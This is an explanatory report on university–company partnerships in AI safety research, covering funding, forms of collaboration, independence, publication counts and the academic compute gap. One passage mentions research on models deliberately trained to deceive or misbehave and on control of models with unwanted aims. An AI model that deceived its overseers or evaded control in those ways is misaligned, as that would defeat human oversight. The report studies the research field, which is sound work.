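# University and Company Partnerships in AI Safety Research: Who Does What, Who Has the Computing Power, and How Independent the Work Is

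## The parties, the forms of partnership and the argument for dividing the work

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Universities and AI companies do much of this work, often together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models, own or rent the computers that run them, and employ the engineers who know the models best. University researchers work in departments from computer science to philosophy, can spend years on a problem, and have salaries that do not depend on selling a model. Money, models and people pass between the two sides under many kinds of arrangement, and the terms affect which questions researchers study, what they can examine and what they publish.

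### What counts as safety research, and who does it

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as work on AI-assisted terrorism and the loss of human control over AI systems. They also document that many people in the field use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems. The choice of definition matters for any comparison between universities and companies, because the narrow one excludes a whole community of scholars who study fairness and accountability.

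Some AI safety research needs no AI model, such as taxonomies of harm, arguments about how advanced systems might come to pursue goals at odds with human interests, and proposals for regulation. Evaluation researchers test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes by posing as malicious users (red-teaming). Interpretability researchers study a model's intermediate computations to find the causes of its behavior. Others try to change the model. They filter its training data, train it further on chosen examples or human ratings (fine-tuning), or look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Much of this work is called alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

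Four kinds of organisation do AI safety research, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from all four: companies (Anthropic, Google Research, Meta), university groups (the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), nonprofits (METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research) and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Knowing an organisation's type tells us little about who funds it. In the neighbouring field of trust and safety, which deals with abuse on online platforms, *Bridging Boundaries* (2025) notes that nonprofits get their money from individual donors and other nonprofits, and sometimes from industry or governments. Researchers also change employers. Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, observe that academic experts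 constantly move to company laboratories and back.

The research someone can do depends heavily on the kind of access they have to a model and on their compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. Compute is often measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, so eight processors running for a full day use 192 GPU-hours.

A *frontier model*, one of the most capable at a given time, usually stays on its developer's machines. Outsiders use it through an *API* (application programming interface), sending inputs over the internet and receiving outputs. They can test whether the model will give instructions for making a poison, but they can't do interpretability research, which requires access to the computations between input and output. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the learned parameters, the numbers set during training,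 and use them to run the model, alter it and inspect its computations. The developer cannot take back copies already downloaded. However, researchers have to find the computing power to run the model, and the parameters often come without the data or code that produced them.

### From a Berkeley centre to the company laboratories

In the mid-2010s, philanthropists set out to make AI safety an academic subject. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists a recommended grant of $1.5 million for a strategic research centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) followed a year later at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it.

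Open Philanthropy made its grant to help build a field, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to give the subject a place within machine learning and make it easier for researchers to learn about it and perhaps move their careers towards it. Russell already had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. The investigators came from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and none of the funders Open Philanthropy listed was an AI company.

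CHAI's programme was theoretical. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. CHAI proposed that the machine's objective should be to help people get what they prefer, and that the machine should be uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence of them. CHAI expressed this mathematically as an *assistance game* between a person and a machine. One result is that a machine solving such a game allows people to switch it off, because when it is unsure what a person wants, the person's attempt to switch it off is evidence that its current plan is bad. Proving this requires mathematicians and time, but very little compute.

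By 2022 the centre had grown to 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and had produced 54 papers in the preceding 18 months (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*). Six students finished doctorates in that time. Most went to universities, including MIT, Stanford, Oregon State and Cornell Tech, but one went to DeepMind and another to the self-driving car company Cruise. Dragan (2023), one of the founding investigators, announced in *Optimized Misalignment*, a short talk to fellow alignment researchers, that she was taking leave from Berkeley to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said that with capabilities increasing, it was time for her to contribute in industry as well.

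Model building moved from universities to companies before researchers did. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that university laboratories built around 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% a decade later. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 notable models from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from academia alone. These figures come from a database that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, so they are not a census, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier". Industry's share is probably even higher among frontier models. Developers also disclose less than they used to. They released 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 without the training code, and API access was the most common form of release.

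### Forms of partnership

Most of the ties between the two sides take one of eight forms, and a single project may combine several.

A *gift* is money a company gives to a university or researcher without contracting for a result. Gifts provide most of CHAI's funding, though they come from foundations and individuals. A *sponsored research agreement* is a contract in which a company pays a university for a stated project, with terms on results, ownership and publication. A *pooled fund* combines money from several donors, and no single donor chooses the projects. The UK AI Security Institute leads one such fund, the Alignment Project, whose backers include OpenAI and Microsoft, as the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

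A *fellowship* supports a person for a fixed period. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced one for outside researchers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive stipends, use of OpenAI's models and technical support, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). *Free credits* let a researcher use a set amount of a company's API without paying. Unlike cash, they can be spent only on that company's services, so they steer the work towards its models.

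A person with a *joint appointment* holds posts at a university and a company at the same time. A professor's leave of absence, such as Dragan's, is a looser tie of the same kind. A *joint paper* has authors from both sides. It may come from a contract, an internship or two people's shared interest in a problem, and readers usually can't tell which from the list of authors. An *outside assessment* is an examination of a developer's models or safety practices by a separate organisation, often a nonprofit or a government institute. The assessor needs the developer's cooperation to examine anything the public can't already use.

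### The case for dividing the work

If companies have the models and universities have the time, the obvious arrangement is for each to do what it does best. OpenAI argues for such a division in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a February 2026 statement announcing a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project. It says frontier laboratories are in a unique position to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and significant compute, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage." It wants outside teams to test different assumptions and pursue conceptual, theoretical and speculative ideas that fit no company's plans. The fields it names include computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

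There are two arguments for dividing the work, and they need different evidence. The first is comparative advantage. Even if a company's staff were better than academics at everything, their time is limited, so the company does best to have them work where their lead is largest, on the models that only the company has access to.

The other argument is about insurance. OpenAI says that today's dominant methods may not scale as it expects, and that the world will then need "uncorrelated" work from outside. Suppose two approaches to alignment each have a one-in-two chance of failing. The chance that both fail is one in four if they fail for unrelated reasons, but one in two if they share the same flaw, in which case the second approach adds no protection. The value of the insurance therefore depends on how different the approaches are. A university group that fine-tunes a company's model by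 the company's own method may do useful work, but it provides less insurance than a complexity theorist who starts from other assumptions.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), both senior academics at the National University of Singapore, propose a similar division of work from the university side in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They discuss AI in research generally, with safety as one example. They argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the technological frontier and should not try, but should instead take up questions too speculative, long-term or geographically diffuse to interest shareholders.

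But they also want universities to act as a counterweight by auditing the models that science relies on and scrutinising companies' claims. The main difference between the two versions is that OpenAI's list of work for outsiders includes neither task. A theorist can leave the frontier models to the company, but an auditor has to examine them.

The argument for universities as a counterweight to companies comes from a concern about incentives. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) pointed out that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business interest in making their models look extremely robust. But the study also stresses the value of companies' deployment data and research talent, and another participant described a prejudice within the AI safety community that a lot of the good research has not come from traditional academia.

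Strauss and colleagues write that in many areas academia establishes the fundamental concepts and companies refine and apply them, citing neural networks, reinforcement learning and transformers. The transformer is an odd example, since researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. Dragan offers a better one. She traces the now standard practice of training models on human comparisons between two outputs back to robotics research of 2015 and 2016, in which a machine learned what a person wanted by having them choose the better of two options. She is describing her own field's influence, but this is the sort of path from university to company that the argument predicts.

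### Two objections

Much long-term work turns out to need large models as well. Dragan's own problem shows how this happens. An AI system that learns from human feedback needs a model of the human, some rule that connects what people choose to what they want. The usual rule treats people as noisily rational. If options A and B are worth r(A) and r(B) to someone, the probability that the person picks A is

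exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

When two options have equal value, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, and when the gap is two units, it predicts that they will choose the better one about 88% of the time. People do not quite behave like this. Dragan reported a theoretical result that even a tiny error in the human model, in the wrong place, can make the system's estimate of what people want badly wrong. She also reported a more hopeful result, that a better human model guarantees a better estimate, under an assumption that is probably not quite true of human behaviour. Both results are reasons to improve the human model. After years of trying, she had made, in her words, "a little bit of progress", and she now hoped to draw on what large models have learned about people. She was expressing a hope at the end of a short talk, not reporting a finding,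 but it shows a theoretical research programme turning to the companies' large models.

Safety research at universities can also require expensive compute, and Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley to buy it. Chesterman and Loy acknowledge that this weakens their own proposal. As AI research grows more expensive, the lack of resources that pushed universities away from the frontier also limits their ability to pursue the neglected questions. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that public compute should support work that companies are likely to neglect, and they list the scrutiny and interpretability of large models first. The switch-off theorem and work in complexity theory don't need expensive compute, but some long-term research does, so the division holds only for long-term research that is also cheap.

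The other objection is that whoever controls access to models sets the research agenda. Chesterman and Loy note that researchers at poorer universities often depend on the free tiers of commercial systems, which a company may restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time. This makes it risky for them to start a project that needs two years of stable access to one model, even if the research question is good.

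A company can also gain some control over research by giving its models away. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted the papers that studied it or its close relatives at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers, around 3% of that year's total. Researchers who could not afford to train a large model studied the one Google had chosen to release, without having to sign an agreement. The count doesn't show how much of this was because BERT was available and how much was because it was a good model, and about 97% of the papers were about something else. Open weights also limit the maker's control in one respect, since researchers who have downloaded a model can use it to study questions the maker would never have approved.

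### The five parts of independence

Controlling access is only one way a company can influence research, so the word "independent" is too imprecise for most partnerships. In the Alignment Project, for example, OpenAI supplies part of the money, but a government institute runs the selection, and OpenAI says its grant does not influence the process. Whether a funded project is independent of OpenAI depends on which of five questions is being asked.

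- Who chooses the question? OpenAI named the priority areas for its fellowship, among them robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. An applicant can propose a topic, but the company drew up the list.
- Who chooses the method? Suppose a company pays a university to test its chatbot and also supplies the set of test prompts. The academics do the testing, but the company has decided what a failure can look like.
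- Who controls access to models and data? A group that studies a closed model through an API can lose its subject overnight if the company retires the model or closes the account.
- Who decides on publication? A contract may let the sponsor read a manuscript before submission, ask for changes or delay it. The right to comment and the right to refuse are very different things.
- Who pays? CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, against less than $1 million from the two other donors listed in EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. A centre can be free of company money and still lean heavily on one funder.

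## Who publishes which safety research: paper counts and interviews

Published papers list their authors' employers, so they are the easiest way to check whether companies and universities divide safety research as both OpenAI and Chesterman and Loy recommend. Several groups of researchers have counted safety papers, but their results differ, largely because they define safety differently and have different rules for crediting a paper with authors from several organisations.

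### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues compared company and university research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "privacy", "alignment" and "evaluation", then had an OpenAI model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

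Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, so most of the analysis divides each paper equally among its authors and credits each share to the author's institution. Suppose a paper with 200 citations has four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the sample. OpenAI gets half a paper and 100 citations, Stanford gets a quarter of a paper and 50 citations, and the remaining quarter isn't counted. Because so many co-authors work outside the eleven institutions, this method reduces the 1,178 safety papers to 693, with 438 for the universities and 255 for the companies. It also gives a student who ran all the experiments the same credit as someone who only commented on a draft.

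The same method gives these figures for all generative AI research, safety papers included:

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **All five companies** | **78** | **1,527** | **119,845** |
| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
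| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| UC Berkeley | 23 | 421 | 9,705 |
| MIT | 20 | 607 | 12,276 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
| New York University | 17 | 411 | 7,136 |
| **All six universities** | **22** | **3,578** | **78,858** |

The universities published more than twice as many papers, but the average company paper had about three and a half times as many citations. Even after adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper's odds of being among the most cited 1% were about 4.5 times as high as a university paper's.

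Averages like these depend heavily on a few famous papers. The dataset is missing the roughly 13,000 citations of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. Including them would raise the companies' average from 78 to 87. Microsoft is barely ahead of the University of Washington. Citations also measure attention, and a paper about a famous model will get plenty of it whether or not the research is good.

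About one in six company papers was on safety, compared with about one in eight university papers. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any single university, but no other company did. Company safety research focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of it done before a model's release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias, such as studies of whether a model makes systematic errors about people of a particular race, sex or income when it helps sort patients or job applicants.

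Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern to commercial incentives and to a tradition of existential-risk thinking that treats the model itself as the danger. Another cause may be that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. A company that hires mostly from the safety community would publish little on bias even if it had no commercial reason to avoid the subject.

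The most quoted finding is about AI systems already in use. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words linked to eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers (67) and 6% of university papers (217) matched. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical settings to the companies' 9. But companies nearly matched universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, with 24 papers to 28, although they published less than half as much overall. This fits the commercial explanation, since a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product, while research on how persuasive it is might mainly help people who want to sue the company.

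The search was narrow. For medicine, it looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could easily miss a paper about patients or diagnoses. The universities' 6% is only slightly better than the companies' 4%, even though universities don't sell chatbots. University researchers face a different obstacle, since the companies own the records of what users ask and what the models answer.

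### The topics companies were expected to neglect

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked only at companies and tried to predict which topics those companies would leave to others. They defined safety research more narrowly, as technical work towards AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, which excludes most work on bias. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness (how a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and 9 about tests for dangerous abilities. Those four topics account for 86% of the papers.

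Because companies don't publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also asked how research on each topic would help a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and products. They expected three topics to stay neglected.

- *Model organisms of misalignment* are fairly simple models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, much as biologists study disease in mice. They let researchers test whether safety techniques work. For a company, though, they do little to improve the product, may alarm the public and may strengthen the case for regulation. If the company later ends up in court, they could also help to show that it knew of the danger.
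- *Multi-agent safety* deals with what happens when AI systems interact, for example when pricing programs collude against customers. It is hard to say which developer is to blame for such a failure, so each has less reason to prevent it.
- *Safety by design* looks for alternatives to today's methods of building AI, ideally ones that come with a mathematical proof of safety. It is slow, speculative work and unlikely to improve a product soon.

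They hedged the first two predictions because Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms and DeepMind had published multi-agent work that fell outside the search. They also found no company papers on *control*, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it has aims its developer doesn't want. They expected companies to start working on it once outsiders had shown the approach was promising.

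Strauss and colleagues, whose data run eight months longer, still found company research on the safety of AI agents "notably absent". Between 2019 and mid-2026, the three main machine learning conferences published 45 papers on multi-agent safety, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms, so universities evidently hadn't filled the gap there either. But these totals don't separate company papers from the rest, and companies publish a good deal of research on their own websites, so it remains unclear which of these topics companies have taken up since 2024.

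The list of 80 papers is incomplete. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post on the web forum LessWrong about the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two more that a generous definition would include, and two blog posts that he thought were as good as some Anthropic updates in the dataset. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search keyword in their titles and that the company's website didn't link to them. The Anthropic updates were included because Anthropic's website called them papers. Adding Conmy's five papers would raise interpretability from 24% of the total to 28% without changing the order of topics. The gaps affect the comparison between companies more, because it depends partly on what each company calls a paper.

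A more serious gap is the research that companies never release. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for keeping safety work private: publishing it may help competitors make their models more capable, it may show attackers how to get around a defence, or staff may not want to spend weeks writing it up. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

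AI research in general shows a similar decline at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of empirical papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. The share of papers with industry funding has also fallen since 2020, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests this may be because companies now publish through their own channels. So we can't tell from a falling count whether a company is doing less safety research or sharing less of it.

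### Leading a paper and appearing on one

The conference totals for control and model organisms come from an informal 2026 count of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 as AI safety. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. The classifier put fairness and ethics in a separate category, so this count also uses the narrower definition of safety.

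A second pass through the full texts found confirmed ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders in about 600 papers, roughly a quarter of those with readable text. The share fell from five of nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth has come from people with no visible connection to the organisations usually associated with the field.

The ranking of those organisations depends on how papers are credited. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an academic AI institute in Quebec, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. If a paper is credited to every organisation with an author on it, companies dominate, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's staff therefore co-wrote at least 65 safety papers that others led.

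The counting rules can credit the same paper very differently. In a hypothetical case, a university student leads a paper with ten authors, nine academics and one mentor at Google DeepMind. The ranking by lead organisation gives the company no credit, the method in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives it a tenth of a paper, and the ranking by any affiliation gives it a whole paper. The lead ranking also favours MATS and Mila over companies. It credits a fellowship programme even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements, and the people who made the count say their classifier was lax about naming non-corporate organisations as leaders.

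Still, the gap between 42 and 107 is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that company staff often co-author and mentor research outside their own laboratories. This may help outsiders a lot, since a mentor can steer a student away from ideas that have already failed inside a company. But it also complicates the argument for outside research as insurance, because an academic paper may share the company's assumptions if the mentor proposed the project, which the author list doesn't show.

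The topics give some reason to worry about this. Interpretability is the largest subject in the conference count, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Those resemble the two largest subjects in the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely, has 27 papers, about 1% of the total. Theorists may well publish elsewhere, and two groups can study interpretability in very different ways. But these conferences show little sign of outsiders specialising in the conceptual work that OpenAI says it wants from them.

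For AI as a whole, joint papers are a minority and academics usually lead them. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations from 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences from 2010 to 2023. About 9% of the papers (1,919) listed both a university and a company. This share rose from around 2017, peaked around 2020 and then fell. First authors usually do most of the writing in this field. On joint papers, first authors were evenly split between universities and companies in 2010, but soon about 80% were academics.

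Yamauchi and Katsurai also trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without a company author. It was right 61% of the time on an equal mix of the two, where guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the two groups differ little in content, but the evidence is weak because a company could suggest a project without the abstract showing it. The sample is also far from representative of frontier safety research. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba each had more than 500 joint papers and Google had 57, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten most active companies.

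Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the five companies and six universities they studied. This may be consistent with the conference count, which includes company partnerships with fellowship programmes, nonprofits and any university in the world.

### People with two employers, and people who move

Some authors work for both a university and a company, and the counts handle them awkwardly. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single employer, choosing one of the eleven institutions in their study if the author listed any of them. Yamauchi and Katsurai called a paper joint if it listed at least one university and one company, so a paper written by a single professor with a part-time company post could count as joint.

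Such dual affiliations are rare across science. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a study of authors with more than one affiliation, which found that at most 4.6% in any discipline combined a university with a company. They seem to be more common in computing. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), based on conversations within the field, describes a clear rise in joint posts at American universities. Professors used to consult for a company one day a week and over the summer. By 2019 many were splitting their time equally, or spending four days at the company and one at the university, sometimes with no end date. One reason was access to computing resources that universities couldn't offer. A paper by someone in such a post may list only the university and so look like purely academic work.

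Other researchers leave universities altogether. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Studies of later moves usually rely on the affiliations printed on papers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used 786,118 AI papers to reconstruct careers across 10,381 institutions, focusing on people whose publications span at least five years. This method cannot track people after they join a company and stop publishing, for example to work on unpublished safety tests.

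Jurowetzki and colleagues studied 143,000 AI researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to a summary in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). They found that moves from universities to companies were becoming more common, and that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited and less novel their papers became. This can still be consistent with the high citation counts of company papers in the table above if companies recruit people who are already prominent and a few laboratories with famous models raise the company average. The study also covers all of AI and ends in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it may not describe someone who joins Anthropic's alignment staff today.

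None of these figures measures how good the research is. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under Stein-Perlman's post, thought that counting papers was a poor strategy and that research outside the company laboratories had probably produced more progress on safety in total, though he offered no measurement. Stein-Perlman noted that counts miss valuable work that never becomes a paper. Chesterman and Loy add that counts are becoming even less useful because AI systems can now inflate the number of papers with almost no effort. They want universities to hire and promote people for robust results and replications instead.

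### What researchers say each setting is good for

Interviews can show what paper counts can't, such as why researchers avoid a method or choose where to work. For *Studying People to Study AI*, a team in Toronto and Montreal surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The questions were about research with human participants, such as experiments on whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. About 71% of those surveyed work at universities, as do 14 of the interviewees. Two other interviewees work at nonprofits and one in industry, so what follows is mostly how academics see researchers outside universities.

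Interviewees thought universities were best suited to this kind of research because they have ethics boards and are more neutral. Companies and nonprofits often have no formal ethics review, so it is hard for them to study people in risky situations. A manager at a European nonprofit deals with this by funding student fellowships at universities.

But university researchers do fewer human studies than they think would be valuable. In the survey, they named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by money and access to participants. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon a fully planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some supervisors also discourage human studies, so students who don't have to follow a company's product plans still may not be free to choose their questions. One doctoral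 student described working the questions they cared about into a thesis that still had to look like ordinary AI research.

The interviewees valued companies' staff and usage data but doubted that companies would always study the data rigorously or neutrally. One academic said that companies should become "more academic" if they want to do more than internal A/B testing, which compares how users respond to different versions of a product. This shift may have begun. *Studying People to Study AI* notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focused until very recently on what models can do, and it cites studies of real users from 2025 and 2026. Most of the paper counts end too early to include these studies.

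The interviewers recommend that nonprofits arrange for academics to use company data under independent ethical oversight. The nonprofit staff they spoke to had no ethics boards of their own, so a university would probably still have to provide that oversight.

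## How much computing power academics have: surveys and allocation records

The academics interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* mostly lacked time, money and participants. Researchers who train models or study their inner workings also need graphics processors (GPUs), and companies own the largest collections. The surveys of academics' access to GPUs cover AI or language researchers as a whole, so they give only a rough idea of what a university safety group has.

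### What researchers report

The earliest figures come from Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. In July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, they surveyed members of the main society for research on language processing and got 312 replies, about a quarter from industry. Of those who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, together accounting for 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. In the previous year, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects.

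Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that industry researchers had more GPUs than academics, but their test could easily have missed a real difference, because averages are very noisy when one person has 3,000 GPUs and most have a handful. Researchers at large companies did report more GPUs, and that group had the most people with exceptionally large numbers. Researchers at small companies had some of the lowest numbers yet reported the least trouble running experiments, so how many GPUs someone needs evidently depends a lot on what they work on.

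*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the most quoted figures, from an April 2024 survey of 50 academics, mostly PhD students, at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped ones could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Respondents relied on their university's cluster, and 85% had no budget to rent cloud computing. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a turn on the cluster, and 66% rated their satisfaction with it at three out of five or lower.

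Universities differed widely. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, then the newest data-centre GPU, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer. The survey had only 50 respondents, recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it can't show how common either situation is. The 2021 survey included no African researchers. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have enough compute for complex tasks.

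*Resource Democratization* reports a survey of more than 500 people, who worried more about talent and data than about compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the results may be compatible, because someone who has spent years choosing projects that fit on four GPUs may not feel short of GPUs. The 2021 survey asked about particular experiments that people had been unable to run, which is probably a better way to detect a shortage than asking what worries them.

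### What published papers used

Papers provide a larger sample than surveys. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Only papers on pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, used significantly more than the rest.

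The number of GPUs did not differ significantly between academic and industry papers either, but this is a poor measure of computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* lists the A100, a data-centre GPU, at about 310 trillion calculations a second and the RTX 3090, a consumer card, at about 70 trillion. Four A100s are as fast as about 18 RTX 3090s. When Hao and colleagues measured speed, industry dominated the top of the range.

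*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, the speed of the hardware behind the median paper rose from 91 trillion to 1,248 trillion calculations a second. The 2025 figure is almost exactly the speed of four A100s, so the usual estimate of "about four GPUs" still held that year. Of the 2025 papers that stated how many GPUs they used, only 12% used nine or more. Papers with industry authors tended to use more powerful hardware.

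Chen and colleagues also asked whether papers with more computing power were cited more. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84–90% of the computing power but received 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, they found that papers with ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, on average.

This is encouraging for academics, but papers are a biased source because they leave out experiments that nobody could afford to run. They are also incomplete. Chen and colleagues found both the type and the number of GPUs in only 38.5% of the papers they collected, and their measure doesn't account for how long the GPUs ran. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with what the first authors told them and found that 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated. The authors had probably used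 some of the extra GPUs for experiments they left out.

### The retreat from expensive topics

If academics adapt to having few GPUs, they should write a smaller share of the papers in subjects that need the most GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this in about 1.2 million publications from 25 subfields of machine learning, counting terms such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "distributed computing" in abstracts from 2012 to 2021. A 10% rise in such terms went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%.

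It's hard to tell from this whether academics left topics that need a lot of computing power because they didn't have enough, or companies entered those topics, published heavily and raised the amount needed. In the second case, the academic share would fall even if no professor changed subject. The hardware data are more direct evidence of a gap in computing power. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with an industry author reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

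Few academics could build large models even with outside help. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 alone and universities built one alone. The largest model of this general kind from an academic-led team was a protein model trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that money for GPUs would solve only part of the problem, because large clusters break down and need specialist engineers, while PhD students usually work alone or in small teams.

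So academics increasingly study models that companies have already trained. Google's BERT spread through conference papers after its release, as described in the first section. In the papers from 2022 to 2024 that Hao and colleagues collected, Meta's open-weight Llama models had become the most used, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT models.

Besiroglu and colleagues warn that a popular model release can become a standard that keeps competing designs from developing. They worry more that the most capable models will get less outside scrutiny because academics can't build anything comparable. An academic who finds a flaw in Llama still doesn't know whether the closed models people use at work have it too.

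### What 9,600 GPU-hours can buy

A research group that runs four GPUs continuously for 100 days uses 9,600 GPU-hours (4 × 24 × 100), while a company that runs 1,000 GPUs for a week uses 168,000.

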